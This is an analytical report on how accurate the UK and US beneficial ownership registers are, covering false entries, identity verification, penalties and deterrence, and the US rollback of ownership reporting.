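For nearly eight years after companies began filing in June 2016, the UK's register of people with significant control (PSCs) had no equivalent of an auditor or a back-check. Companies House lacked the power to question most of what companies sent. According to *PSC register data under the spotlight*, a commentary by the law firm Osborne Clarke, the government's position was broadly that outsiders would scrutinise a public register and expose companies that broke the rules. In October 2019, the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's statutory *Post-Implementation Review of the People with Significant Control Register* recommended keeping the register. Most of the evidence on false entries from this period comes from campaign groups that downloaded the data.

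### Impossible entries

In November 2016, Global Witness and thirty volunteer data scientists spent a weekend analysing the filings of the first 1.3 million companies. Global Witness' *What Does the UK Beneficial Ownership Data Show Us?* lists 2,160 owners whose year of birth was given as 2016, and others whose year of birth was given as 9988. The form let people enter their nationality as free text, and the filings contained more than 500 ways of writing "British".

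The 2,160 were about 0.15% of the owners then on the register, and many had probably typed the filing date instead of their date of birth. According to Global Witness and Open Ownership's *Learning the lessons from the UK's public beneficial ownership register* (2017), Companies House then changed its online form to refuse ages over 110, but only to show a warning for other ages over 100 or under 16. In 2019, Global Witness still found a London address with several companies apparently controlled by children under two.

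Checks like these remove impossible answers but do not show whether a possible one is true. Somebody born in 1964 can still enter 1946 by mistake, and somebody who wants to hide their identity can enter any plausible date.

Some entries for the same company can't all be true. In data from June 2024, Jofre and Knobel found a company with 41 owners who each claimed between 25% and 50% of the votes, which adds up to at least 1,025%. The company's name suggests that it manages a block of flats. If so, the 41 may be flat owners with one vote each, or 2.4% of the total, which is below the 25% threshold for votes.

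Software could easily add up the minimum shareholdings for each company, but it should query a total above 100% rather than reject it, because correct entries can add up to more than that. UK law treats people who act together as each holding their combined shares. If two such people own 20% each and a third person owns 60%, the register should show 40%, 40% and 60%.

### Companies named in place of people

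A UK company can name a foreign company as its owner only if the foreign company has shares listed on certain stock exchanges. In the register as of 1 March 2018, Global Witness found 10,150 companies whose named owner was a company from a country without an eligible exchange. Of these foreign owners, 72% were registered or had an address in a secrecy jurisdiction, a place whose laws make it hard to find out who owns a company.

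Tax Policy Associates later estimated that about 50,000 companies were breaking this rule. Much of the difference from Global Witness's count may come from the method. Global Witness counted only owners from countries with no eligible exchange, so it left out, for example, every unlisted German company. Tax Policy Associates started with all foreign companies named as owners and removed those it could identify as listed. It found no complete list of the world's listed companies, so some of the 50,000 may have complied with the law.

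An early trial suggests that many of these filers had misunderstood the rule. In February 2017 Companies House identified 4,500 companies that had named a company in a tax haven as their owner. It wrote to about 250 of them, and about 70% changed their entries, according to Global Witness and Open Ownership. Nobody checked whether the new entries were true, and a company that had used the foreign owner to hide somebody could have entered another false name.

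### Circles and very busy owners

In the simplest circular ownership, company A names company B as its owner and company B names company A. Each entry looks valid by itself because a UK company may name another as its owner. Global Witness loaded the register into a database designed for networks, searched for companies that controlled themselves through others, and found 328, although UK law prohibits circular shareholdings.

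In the same database, another 46,042 companies belonged to structures whose top company had stated that it had no PSC. Following the chain of owners from any of these companies would not lead to a person.

In 2018 the register listed only 31 people as controlling more than 100 companies each, including one with 1,193. By June 2024 the highest figure for one person was 1,296, according to Jofre and Knobel. Earlier investigations had linked that person to a firm that sells shelf companies, which are dormant companies kept for customers who want an existing one. Such an entry can be accurate, because the person listed may really own the company until it is sold, but it becomes false if the buyer doesn't update it.

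Others may be nominees, people who lend their names to hide somebody else's. Global Witness found more than 800 people who were directors of over 100 companies each, compared with the 31 who were owners of that many. It took this as a sign that the register had forced many companies with nominee directors to reveal more about who controlled them. But the numbers would look the same if the agents who supply nominee owners used each one for fewer companies.

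Global Witness repeated its analysis in 2019.

| Companies with a possible false entry | March 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| State that they have no PSC | 335,010 | 336,224 |
| Name a foreign company that is unlikely to qualify | 10,150 | 8,872 |
| Have an owner who controls over 100 companies | over 9,000 | 6,711 |
| Belong to a circle | 328 | 487 |

Most statements that a company has no PSC may well be true, so none of these counts measures how many companies lied. But if public scrutiny had been enough to clean up the register, all four should have fallen. Two did, the largest barely moved, and the number of companies in circular ownership structures rose by almost half. Campaigners could find suspicious entries but had no power to make anyone correct them.

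Global Witness and Jofre and Knobel published their code, so others can repeat their counts. Counts from firms that sell company checks and don't publish their methods are useful only for deciding where to look.

### Powers to query and remove

The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 gave Companies House powers that it began to use in March 2024. It can formally query an entry. If the company does not answer, Companies House can add a warning note to the register, seek a prosecution or start to strike the company off. It can also remove misleading information itself.

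By 31 March 2026, Companies House had removed 151,000 registered office addresses, 119,000 addresses of directors and other officers, and 95,200 addresses of people with significant control (PSCs), according to its *Third progress report on the implementation and operation* (2026). It replaces a misused office address with its own, and strikes off the company if the company doesn't supply a proper one.

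It is sensible to check addresses first, because criminals often register companies at the homes of strangers, who then receive the companies' debt letters. An address is also easier to check than an owner, since the person who lives there will usually complain if it is false. But removing a false address does not reveal who owns the company.

Clusters of companies at one address can lead to bigger cases. In one, the High Court shut down three linked firms that had helped to register more than 11,000 UK companies, mainly for clients in China. The firms had done no money-laundering checks, and thousands of the companies had no real presence in the UK. Companies House has taken enforcement action against more than half of the companies the three firms helped to register.

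Companies House had put warning notes on only 1,060 companies by March 2026, so the absence of a note doesn't mean that staff have checked an entry and found it correct.

### Proving who you are

ONS (2024), from the UK's statistics office, came closest to testing how many owners on the old register did not exist, although it was studying the characteristics of business owners and not looking for fraud. It tried to match PSC records from January 2024 with the 2021 census. Of the 9.39 million records that had a name, a month and year of birth, and a suitable country of residence, 66% matched somebody in the census. From samples checked by hand, ONS estimated that 97% of these matches were correct and that it had found 98% of the true matches.

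Most of the 3.2 million unmatched records probably belong to real people. The census covered only England and Wales, and some owners moved there after March 2021 or did not return a form. Records with a London postcode or a foreign nationality matched less often, as expected if migration explains many of the gaps. Invented people would also be among the unmatched records, but nobody can tell how many. A criminal who used a stranger's real name and date of birth could have produced a match.

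Identity verification became compulsory on 18 November 2025. A person proves who they are with photo identification, such as a passport, and receives an 11-digit personal code that they must attach to each of their roles. New directors must verify before their appointment, and new PSCs within 14 days. Existing directors had to verify by the time their company filed its next annual confirmation statement, so their deadlines were spread over 12 months.

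People can verify their identity through a government website or through an authorised corporate service provider, such as an accountant or a company formation agent. These agents had verified 783,000 people by the end of March 2026, about a fifth of the total. They must be based in the UK and supervised by a money-laundering regulator.

An agent who verifies a paying client has the same conflict of interest as an auditor hired by the factory it inspects. Companies House lists "complicit" agents among the common ways the register is abused. By March 2026 it had removed 56 agents from the scheme and suspended 74. These numbers don't measure how often agents approve people they shouldn't. Companies House could measure that by asking a random sample of each agent's clients to verify again through the government website.

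### The end of the transition

The 12-month transition ended in November 2026. Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) reports that around 90% of live companies have complied. ABC Money's *About 90% of live companies complete Companies House identity checks* (2026) gives more detailed figures as of 11 November.

| Figure | Meaning |
|---|---|
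| 88.1% of companies | Had met the verification requirements tied to their confirmation statement |
| 11.4% of companies | Were on a pathway to compliance or enforcement |
| 85.55% of appointments due | Had a verified person |
| 82.94% of all appointments | Had a verified person |

An appointment is one role in one company, so the 12.18 million verified appointments represent far fewer people. Based on the percentages, about 2.5 million appointments remained unverified, and 2.1 million of those were already overdue.

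The 88.1% figure is weaker evidence about owners than it seems. To file its confirmation statement, a company has to show that its directors have verified their identities, but its PSCs submit their codes separately, so a company could meet the requirement with an unverified owner. Companies House told ICAEW, the accountants' professional body, that non-compliance was a particular issue among PSCs (*Companies House cracks down on ID non-compliance*, 2026). Many are also directors and don't realise that they have to use the code a second time.

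The published figures include 4.54 million verified PSC appointments but no percentage for PSCs alone. Jofre and Knobel counted 6.5 million links between owners and entities in June 2024, 96% of them to individuals. If the number of links to individuals is still about the same, roughly 73% of PSC appointments have a verified person. The true share could be several points higher or lower, because the register has changed since 2024 and the two sources may count differently.

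The first prosecutions have taken place, and Companies House says that by the end of March 2027 every company will have met the identity check requirements or be on the way to compliance or enforcement. It also plans to mark overdue entries on the public register but has not said when, according to Market Business News' *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments*. A company on the way to compliance or enforcement still has an unverified person, so the target could be met while millions of appointments remained unverified.

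Verification has led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data, equal to about 0.6% of the verified appointments. This is not the error rate of the old register, because people with the most to hide are probably over-represented among those who have not verified, and an identity check does not test most of what an ownership entry contains, such as the size of a shareholding.

The approaching deadline also prompted companies to change their entries. In the week before verification became compulsory, Companies House accepted 15,300 changes to PSC records, 62% more than in the same week of 2024. Some of these will have come from honest owners tidying up their records. Others may have come from hidden owners replacing an invented name with that of a cooperative real person, and the total doesn't show how many changes were of each kind.

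### A real person who is not the owner

Identity verification establishes whether the person on the register exists and agreed to be there. An ownership register also has to be right about whether that person controls the company, which a passport doesn't show.

Suppose a man wants a UK company to hold money he has stolen. He pays a woman called Anna £500 a year to appear as the owner. Anna holds all the shares on paper, but she has signed a private agreement to vote as he tells her and a transfer form that lets him take the shares at any time. UK law treats the shares as his, so the company should name him as its person with significant control (PSC).

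Anna verifies her identity with her own passport, receives her code and attaches it to the company. The register now shows a verified owner with between 75% and 100% of the shares. The entry is false, although everything it states about Anna's identity is true. It may mislead people more than before, because a supplier could take her verified identity as confirmation that she owns the company.

The reform still makes the man's scheme harder. Before November 2025 he could have invented Anna or used a stranger's name without telling her. Now he needs a real person who will cooperate, and the police have somebody to question. It is also easier to see how many companies Anna claims to own, because Companies House can link her records by her code. Researchers used to have to guess from a name, a month of birth and an address whether two records described the same person.

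An agent can avoid checks on people who own many companies by hiring more nominees. If investigators looked only at owners with more than 100 companies, as Global Witness did, ten nominees with 100 companies each could cover 1,000 companies without attracting attention. Companies House lists "front directors", who are named as directors on someone else's behalf, among the common forms of abuse.

In 2018 PrivatBank, a Ukrainian bank, was suing its former owners, alleging that they had taken money through shell companies they secretly owned. They denied the allegations. Much of the money had supposedly gone to three UK companies, all of which had stated in 2017 that they had no person with significant control (PSC). In early 2018 two of them named the same Ukrainian man, whose address was in the city where the bank had its headquarters. An identity check could have established that he existed,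 but not whether he controlled the companies, which was the question in the court case.

Checking who controls a company requires other evidence, such as who can instruct the bank, who receives the profits and who provided the money. Companies House holds lists of shareholders, which could reveal owners who do not use a nominee. But Jofre and Knobel point out that it keeps these lists separate from the PSC data and in a form that computers cannot easily read, so nobody can routinely compare the two. In Anna's case the comparison would find nothing wrong, because the shareholder list names her too.

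### What banks can add

Banks see some of the evidence that Companies House lacks, because they must find out who owns a business customer before they open an account. Since 2020, the UK's money-laundering rules have also required banks, accountants, lawyers and other regulated firms to send Companies House a discrepancy report if their findings differ materially from the register.

A bank can also face heavy penalties for serving a criminal, so its motives differ from its customer's, much as a coal supplier's differ from a power station's. Discrepancy reports should therefore work well where a company has told the bank the truth but its register entry is wrong, including where the entry was an honest mistake or nobody updated it after a sale.

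Bank checks work less well when a company names a stand-in, such as Anna, instead of the man who really owns it. When the company applies for an account, it names Anna as its owner, and she shows her passport. The register gives the same name because the same person supplied both records, so the bank has no discrepancy to report. The bank might discover the real owner later if the profits all go to a stranger, or if the company wants a loan that only he can guarantee.

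Reports to Companies House can only cover companies that use a regulated firm with a duty to file them. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 companies have nominee owners, 600 of them bank in the UK, and banks discover and report the real owner at a tenth of those. Even if Companies House corrected all 60 entries, 940 would still be false. Some of the most likely abusers, such as companies with no real presence in the UK, may hold their accounts abroad.

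Jofre and Knobel similarly object that discrepancy reports can expose contradictions about a single company but may miss false information that several companies report consistently. A discrepancy report also does not establish which record is wrong, so Companies House has to ask the company. Until 2024, it could do little if the company repeated its first answer.

### How the government measures accuracy

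The three measures that Lloyd gave Parliament (up-to-date confirmation statements, verified identities, and corrections or removals) do not include discrepancy reports. Anna's company would file its statement on time, have a verified owner and need no correction, so it would count as accurate on all three.

The number of corrections is also hard to interpret. In the year to March 2026, Companies House used its new powers on about 158,000 companies. From April to October 2026 it took 138,000 actions, towards a target of 225,000 by March 2027, according to ABC Money. These numbers depend on both how many false entries the register contains and how much effort staff put into finding them, so a rise or fall does not show on its own whether the register has become more accurate.

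In a survey commissioned by Companies House, 86% of businesses agreed that the reforms would make its data easier to trust. The survey measures confidence in the register, which could rise even if the entries became no more accurate.

Companies House could use its new powers to measure the error rate directly. It could choose 500 companies at random and require each to supply its shareholder list, any agreements about how people may use their votes, and the names of those who can instruct its bank. If 50 of the 500 had named the wrong owner, the estimated error rate would be about 10%, give or take three points. The true rate would probably be higher, because the check would miss arrangements that nobody had written down.

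## Penalties in law and penalties imposed

A company that deliberately files a false entry has presumably weighed what it gains against what it might lose. Regulators can change that calculation by catching more offenders or punishing them more harshly, but not merely by measuring how many companies name the wrong owner.

### When a false report pays

A company that cares only about money will misreport if

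gain > chance of detection × penalty

The penalty here means everything the company pays if the regulator catches it, including any allowances it should have bought. Suppose a cement company in the EU carbon market saves €700,000 by leaving 10,000 tonnes of emissions out of its report when allowances cost €70 each. If the chance of being caught is 5%, the penalty must exceed €14 million to make honest reporting cheaper. If inspectors raised that chance to 25%, a penalty just over €2.8 million would be enough.

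A company can't pay more than it has. If the cement company's assets are worth €5 million, a €14 million fine deters it no more than a €5 million one, and misreporting is profitable on average unless the chance of detection is above 14%.

Penalties can be smaller if inspectors check old reports. If each year's inspection also covers the records of the previous four years, a false report has a 5% chance of being discovered in each of five years, or about 23% overall. A penalty of about €3.1 million for each false report would then be enough.

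Many managers would report honestly even if lying were profitable, and others overestimate how likely they are to be caught. The condition is therefore most useful for predicting what the least honest companies will do.

### What the law allows

| Programme | Maximum penalty | What it punishes | Penalties imposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US greenhouse gas reporting | $124,426 per violation; each day can count separately | Nonfiling, late filing and false filing | Six settlements with gas importers by October 2024, including ones of $209,000, $241,562 and $247,601 |
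| US Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) | $71,545 per violation; each day can count separately | Nonfiling, late filing and false filing | Examples of $22,900, $45,400 and $63,800 |
| EU carbon market: fixed charge | €100 a tonne, rising with consumer prices since 2013 | Missing allowances | Each country keeps its own count |
| EU carbon market: national penalties | Varies by country | Nonfiling and false filing | Each country keeps its own count |
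| UK register of people with significant control (PSCs) | Unlimited fine and two years in prison | Nonfiling and false filing | 640 convictions from March 2018 to March 2025, with an average fine of about £530 |
| US Corporate Transparency Act | $500 a day before inflation adjustments, plus a $10,000 fine and two years in prison | Deliberate nonfiling and false filing | None known |

An EU operator that surrenders too few allowances must pay the fixed charge and still hand over the missing allowances, and governments publish its name. The authority can detect the shortfall by subtracting the allowances surrendered from the emissions reported, so the chance of detection is close to 100%. An operator that has reported honestly therefore gains nothing by surrendering too few.

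The fixed charge does not cover tonnes that an operator left out of a verified report. The EU's Court of Justice settled this in 2015, in a case about the German sugar producer Nordzucker. The company had surrendered allowances for all the emissions in its verified report, but the German authority later found that the report understated its emissions. The court ruled that national law should determine the penalty in such cases. EU law requires national penalties to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" but sets no amount.

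Extending the charge to hidden tonnes would not deter the cement company. If caught, it would pay €1 million plus €700,000 for the missing allowances, an expected cost of €85,000 at a 5% chance of detection. Misreporting would be profitable unless the chance of detection was above about 41%.

In the US, EPA enforces greenhouse gas reporting under the Clean Air Act. *Yes, Inflation Affects Everything*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists the 2025 maximum penalty, and eCFR's *Civil Monetary Penalty Inflation Adjustment* lists the maximum for the TRI. If EPA applied the maximum to every day of delay, a factory that filed a single TRI form a year late could owe $26 million.

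Actual TRI settlements are far smaller. A galvanizing works in New Jersey failed to report its nickel for three years and paid $63,800 after an EPA inspection, according to Environmental Resource Center, a training company. That is about $21,000 for each missing year. Lion's *EPA Enforcement Roundup* describes a New York manufacturer that paid $45,400 for two years of unreported nitrate compounds. A metal finisher in Puerto Rico paid $22,900 for late reports on one chemical and inaccurate data on two others. These cases aren't a random sample, so they don't show the typical fine.

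The Corporate Transparency Act has had the least enforcement. The Treasury had declined to fine US citizens or domestic companies even before their exemption became permanent (Weissinger and McClanahan, 2026, *FinCEN Finalizes Changes to the Corporate Transparency Act*).

### Gas importers who did not file

EPA's *Enforcement of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* lists 14 notices of violation and six settlements, all involving importers of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the refrigerant gases that the US has been phasing down. The list therefore does not show whether EPA has penalised any power station or factory for its emissions report. EPA may have started with importers partly because their shipments pass through customs, which makes a missing report easier to spot.

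One importer, Artsen Chemical America, agreed to pay $247,601 to settle allegations that it had filed no reports for 2016 to 2020, according to Climate Case Chart's *In re Artsen Chemical America, LLC*. Two other importers settled cases over failure to file reports on time, according to Climate Case Chart's *In re Combs Investment Property, LP* and *In re Waysmos USA, Inc*.

Artsen's penalty came to about $49,500 per missing report. If not filing saved Artsen the programme's average reporting cost of about $7,650 a year, the penalty would deter a similar company only if the chance of detection were above about 15%. An importer's paperwork is probably simpler than a refinery's, so Artsen probably saved less and a lower chance would be enough. But a company that wants to hide large imports may gain much more than the cost of the paperwork.

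### The man who reported himself

Kevin Brewer, who ran a business that set up companies for clients, thought Companies House made it too easy to register false details. In 2013 he registered John Vincent Cable Services Ltd and named Vince Cable, then the Business Secretary, as a director and shareholder. He then wrote to Cable to tell him. In 2016 he registered Cleverly Clogs Ltd under the names of the MP James Cleverly and Baroness Neville-Rolfe, the minister responsible for Companies House, according to Scottish Legal News' *Backlash after man becomes first person convicted under laws he wanted enforced*.

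The Insolvency Service, which investigates and prosecutes company offences, charged Brewer under a 2006 law. He pleaded guilty in March 2018, and the court fined him £1,602 and ordered him to pay over £10,400 in costs. The government's press release, reproduced in Tax Research UK's *Companies House is a national disgrace* (2018), called the case the UK's "first ever" successful prosecution for false company information.

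Stubley (2018), in *Companies House lambasted for trumpeting conviction of fraud whistleblower Kevin Brewer*, reports that another company had a director whose Italian name meant "The Chicken Thief" and whose occupation was "fraudster". In October 2017 the business department confirmed it had taken no action against those responsible.

Brewer's conviction is very weak evidence that Companies House could detect false entries, because he had announced his own. Until then, apparently nobody who had registered a false director and kept quiet about it had been convicted. The case may also have discouraged other outsiders from testing the register.

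Companies House replied that Brewer had ignored a warning about the offence before he set up the second company. It has a point, because if testing the system were a defence, fraudsters would claim to be doing that. But a registrar can authorise tests in advance. If approved testers submitted 100 false applications and 40 got through, the registrar could estimate how often its checks miss false applications, which it can't do from prosecutions.

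Parliament has since made false filing easier to prosecute. The offence used to require proof that somebody had filed false information "knowingly or recklessly". Under the current text of *Companies Act 2006, Section 1112* (2006), filing it "without reasonable excuse" is enough. A prosecutor no longer has to prove what a nominee owner knew, but careless, honest filers also face more risk.

### UK fines since Brewer

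Courts convicted 304 companies and 336 directors of offences under the PSC rules between March 2018 and March 2025, according to figures on Parallel Parliament. Fines totalled £336,828. In the last of those years, courts convicted only 13 companies and 13 directors, and fines totalled £21,735.

The Insolvency Service's *FOI111 Response Fines issued to companies* (2025) gives a higher count of 761 convictions, with £398,885 in fines, up to the end of July 2025. The two counts are hard to reconcile because the extra 121 convictions would all have to fall within four months, and the year before those months had only 26. Prosecutions may have surged, or the counts may rely on different records.

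Under either count, a company that breaks the rules runs little risk. The 2024/25 fines work out at 43p for each of the roughly 50,000 companies that Tax Policy Associates thought had unlawfully named a foreign company as their owner, or about £2 each if only 10,000 were breaking the rule.

Since May 2024 Companies House has been able to fine companies without going to court. The law caps these penalties at £10,000, but the scale that Companies House (2024) published runs from £250 for a first minor offence to £2,000 for a fourth very serious one. Companies House's *Annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* records 703 penalties for the year to March 2026, totalling £176,000, or £250 each. All were for failing to deliver a confirmation statement, not for false entries.

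Penalties for late accounts are far more common. Companies House issued 303,412 of them in the same year, worth about £156 million. Software can detect a missing document by checking its due date, whereas detecting a false owner takes an investigation. Criminal cases follow the same pattern. According to the accountancy firm Lanop, courts convicted 360 directors over missing accounts or confirmation statements between January and March 2026 and fined them over £183,000 in total.

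Many companies don't pay their fines. By mid-2025 Companies House had issued 234 penalties under its new powers, worth £58,500, and collected £1,250, according to Not Ltd's *Companies House collects just £1,250 in fines*. If all the fines were £250, five companies had paid in full. The deterrence condition must therefore also include the chance that a fined company pays. Companies House collects a larger share of late-accounts penalties, but in 2025 to 2026 it wrote off more (£106.9 million, some of it from earlier years) than it collected (£93.2 million).

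A fine can also penalise the wrong person. In March 2026 Companies House discovered that criminals had paid people in a Northern Ireland community for their personal details and used them to set up fraudulent companies. Fining the directors named on the register would not have penalised the organisers.

Disqualification, which bars a person from running a company, may worry genuine directors more than a £500 fine. Courts disqualified 23 directors for "serious" failures to file in the first half of 2026, according to MLex's *Hundreds of directors prosecuted over filing issues, says UK's Companies House* (2026). Lanop puts the historical average at around 12 a year for missing accounts. But someone who hides behind a nominee is not on the register as a director, and can find another nominee if the first is disqualified.

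### Do few penalties mean that most companies comply?

A government could argue that it imposes few penalties because few companies break the rules. This is possible, since a threat that worked perfectly would never have to be carried out. But the number of penalties depends on three things:

penalties = violators × chance of detection × chance of punishment once detected

The number of convictions alone doesn't show how many companies broke the law. Thirteen convicted companies could be the only violators, or 13 of 50,000, about one in 3,800.

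Changes over time suggest that UK convictions depend heavily on enforcement effort. The number of companies convicted under the PSC rules fell from 68 in 2019/20 to 23 in 2020/21, then rose to 56 in 2021/22. The pandemic, which disrupted courts and investigations, explains this better than a temporary improvement in compliance. The Crown Prosecution Service, which handles separate cases from the Insolvency Service, began prosecuting 33 Companies Act offences in 2019, two in 2020 and none in 2022, according to its *CPS Freedom of Information Request* (2023).

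Investigators also have limited capacity. In the year to March 2026, Companies House passed 231 cases to the Insolvency Service, which opened 19 investigations as a result, according to Companies House's *Third progress report* (2026). Not every referral deserved an investigation, but the number of investigations probably reflects staffing more than the number of offenders.

A high number of cases can also give a misleading picture of enforcement. EPA's *FY25 Annual Report Enforcement and Compliance* (2026) reports 2,127 concluded civil cases across all its programmes, the most in nine years. According to EDGI, a group that tracks US environmental data and has criticised the administration, 71% of the cases that EPA began and settled in the administration's first year brought no penalty, and inspections fell. If EDGI is right, polluters faced a weaker threat of enforcement even though EPA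 concluded more cases.

A low number of penalties is good evidence of compliance only if the regulator would detect most violations. In the EU emissions market, the regulator would detect most cases of missing allowances but not most false reports. If 500 random checks of reports found no violations, the true violation rate would probably be below 0.6%, and a low number of penalties would then be a sign of compliance.

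### What changes behaviour

Evidence on whether fines deter late filing is mixed. UK companies that file their accounts late are almost certain to be fined, and the fine doubles if they are late two years running. Even so, about 73,000 of the 303,000 penalties in 2025 to 2026, roughly a quarter, were doubled because the company had also been late the year before. Some of these companies may have been unable to pay, and nobody knows how many more would file late without the penalty.

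In a 2005 study of US pulp and paper mills, the economists Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward found a much larger effect. One additional fine cut the rate of water pollution violations across a state by about two-thirds in the following year. Most of the effect came from mills that had not been fined themselves but had learned that the regulator was serious about enforcement. Sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect. The study relied on the mills' own discharge reports, so part of the drop could be mills reporting lower figures instead of polluting less.

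More inspections do not always improve compliance. Doubling them in India had little effect when the extra visits were random. But in a Danish income tax experiment that Henrik Kleven and colleagues published in 2011, randomly chosen taxpayers who received a letter warning of a possible audit then declared more of the income that only they reported. Evasion was already low on wages and other income that employers or banks had reported to the tax office. A second record from somebody with no reason to lie may therefore improve compliance more than the threat of an audit.

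Publicity can be a cheap substitute for inspections. The US workplace safety regulator used to issue a press release when the penalty for a violation exceeded a set amount. In a 2020 paper, the economist Matthew Johnson compared compliance near workplaces whose penalties were just above and just below that amount. He estimated that one press release led to the same improvement in compliance at other workplaces as 210 extra inspections would. Managers may respond less to publicity about paperwork errors than to publicity about dangerous machinery.

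Another option is to block transactions until a company files. Foreign entities that own UK land must declare their owners on a separate register, and those that don't register cannot easily sell, lease or borrow against the property. Companies House calls this a strong deterrent, and 33,140 entities had registered by March 2026, but there is no comparison group to show how many would have registered anyway. Unlike the register's fines, the restriction does not depend on collecting a debt from abroad. Companies House had issued 445 penalty notices for failing to register, worth £23 million, and had reversed, waived or written off 144 of them. Blocking transactions targets missing entries, but an entity that names a false owner can still sell.

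Regulators also offer leniency to companies that correct their own mistakes. Under EPA's Audit Policy, a company can avoid the punitive part of the penalty if it finds a violation through its own audits, discloses it within 21 days and corrects it, usually within 60 days. EPA can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the rule. The Corporate Transparency Act protects a company that corrects an inaccurate report within 90 days of filing it, unless it knew the report was false.

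Suppose a factory discovers that it has missed three years of TRI forms, and that EPA would fine it $63,800 if an inspector found out. If the chance of detection is 4%, staying silent has an expected cost of about $2,550. Even if EPA halved the fine for companies that come forward, the factory would do better to keep quiet. Waiving the fine entirely leaves only the cost of filing the late forms, so it can persuade companies to come forward even where detection is rare.

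Companies House is lenient at a later stage, sending a warning first and imposing no penalty if the company complies within 28 days. In a 2025 pilot, it sent 1,354 warnings to companies that had repeatedly failed to file confirmation statements, and later penalised 66% of them. The rest presumably filed, dissolved or gave a good explanation, but the pilot had no comparison group of unwarned companies, so it cannot show how many filed because of the warning.

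The timing of leniency affects what a company does before the regulator contacts it. EPA's policy excludes violations that inspectors have already found, so a company that wants the benefit has to look for its own mistakes. Under the UK rule, a company can ignore the duty until the warning arrives, file within 28 days and pay nothing. It can do the same the next year, because penalties rise only with earlier offences and it has none on record.

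## When a government withdraws the duty to report

Penalties cannot make companies file once the government cancels the duty to report. Since 2025 the US has cancelled this duty for most of its ownership register and proposed cancelling it for most of its greenhouse gas reports. The legal duty can therefore fail like any other part of a registry, but its failure affects every filer at once. If a registry had a 5% chance of being suspended each year, to take an illustrative figure, it would have about a 60% chance of running for ten years without a break.

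### The Corporate Transparency Act, 2021 to 2026

Congress passed the act with support from both parties as part of a defence bill, overriding President Trump's veto on 1 January 2021. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that runs the register, issued its reporting rule in September 2022 and began taking reports in January 2024. Existing companies had until 1 January 2025 to file, according to Land Line's *BOI reporting*, an article for truck drivers who own their businesses.

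Opponents sued, and courts repeatedly suspended and reinstated the duty to report in the weeks around the deadline. The dates below come from Land Line and Morrison Foerster.

| Date | Event | Duty on US companies |
|---|---|---|
| 3 December 2024 | A federal court blocks the act nationwide | Off |
| 23 December 2024 | An appeals court lifts the order | On |
| 26 December 2024 | Other judges of the same appeals court restore the order | Off |
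| 23 January 2025 | The Supreme Court suspends the order, but another court's order still stands | Off |
| 18 February 2025 | The other court suspends its own order | On |
| 2 March 2025 | The Treasury says it will not fine US citizens or US companies | On, without penalties |
| 26 March 2025 | FinCEN publishes an interim rule that exempts US companies | Off |
| 14 August 2026 | FinCEN's final rule makes the exemption permanent | Off |

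The duty was in force for about 15 of the 89 days from 3 December to 2 March. It was not in force on 1 January, the day by which most companies should have filed.

In December 2025 a federal appeals court reversed an Alabama judge and upheld the act, ruling that Congress had the power to pass it and that on its face it does not breach the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. A petition to the Supreme Court is pending. The Treasury was able to end the duty without a court or Congress because the act lets the Treasury secretary exempt a class of companies if their reports "would not serve the public interest" and would not be highly useful to investigators. The attorney general and the secretary of homeland security agreed in writing to the exemption.

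### How many companies filed

FinCEN had received more than 16 million reports by the end of 2025, according to Treasury OIG's *Summary of BOI Comments and Complaints* (2026). That is about half as many as the 32 million companies it had expected to report. The share of companies that filed is probably lower than half, because some reports may correct or update earlier ones. The companies that did not file cannot all be counted as breaking the rule, because a court order had suspended the duty to report when the main deadline passed.

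Foreign companies registered to do business in the US are a better test, because the interim rule still required them to report and gave them until 25 April 2025 to file. Aschettino's *FinCEN Permanently Frees U.S. Companies and Persons From CTA Beneficial Ownership Reporting* gives FinCEN's latest estimate as 28,000 such companies, of which about 13,000 had filed by the end of 2025. On those figures, 54% had not filed eight months after the deadline. FinCEN had earlier estimated that there were 20,000, which would mean 35% had not filed.

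Both rates are high, and the lower one is close to the 36% that auditors estimated for the second year of the Toxics Release Inventory. Some of the foreign companies may not have known about the rule. Others may have thought the government was unlikely to pursue them because it had stopped fining US companies. We can't tell from the counts how many companies were in each group.

The original rule covered 32 or 33 million companies, depending on the estimate, and the final rule covers about 28,000. More than 99.9% of the companies are therefore no longer covered.

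### Cost against usefulness

The original rule would have cost companies $21.7 billion in the first year and about $3.3 billion a year afterwards, according to Aschettino. That is about $660 for each of the 33 million companies in the first year and $100 a year after that. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in the department's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) that the change relieved millions of law-abiding owners "without compromising our national security". The Treasury also argued that investigators can get ownership information from banks or by subpoena. Of the 118 comment letters FinCEN received, 40 supported the exemptions, 28 opposed them and 50 took no side.

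If the roughly 15 million reports from US companies each cost the average $660, companies had spent about $10 billion of the first-year cost before the duty ended. The exemption therefore mostly saves the later yearly cost, plus whatever the remaining companies would have paid to file for the first time.

Critics say investigators will lose information they cannot easily get another way. According to CBS News' *Musk said he'd "look into" a corporate disclosure law*, the chief prosecutors of a Minnesota county and an Arizona county sued the Treasury in November 2026. They argue that police cannot know in advance which companies they will need to investigate, so the information must be collected from every company beforehand. Without it, they say, investigators must subpoena one bank after another to learn who is behind a shell company.

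Bank records have also become a weaker substitute. In February 2026 FinCEN allowed banks to limit their ownership checks to when a customer first opens an account, when the bank learns something that casts doubt on earlier information, and when its risk assessment calls for a check. If a company changes hands after opening its account and nothing prompts a new check, the bank's record may still name the old owner.

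The hardest objection to answer is that foreign criminals can avoid the remaining duty to report. The Treasury kept the duty for foreign companies because it considered them riskier, but a foreigner who wants to stay hidden can set up a US company, which no longer has to report, instead of registering a foreign one. Honest foreign companies are less likely to go to that trouble, so the register may be left with the companies that investigators care least about.

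### Deleting the records

FinCEN also plans to delete the data it has collected about US companies and US persons. According to Bisanz and colleagues, it will search the database once and identify US persons from documents such as passports and driving licences. It will not delete such data from reports filed after 10 February 2027.

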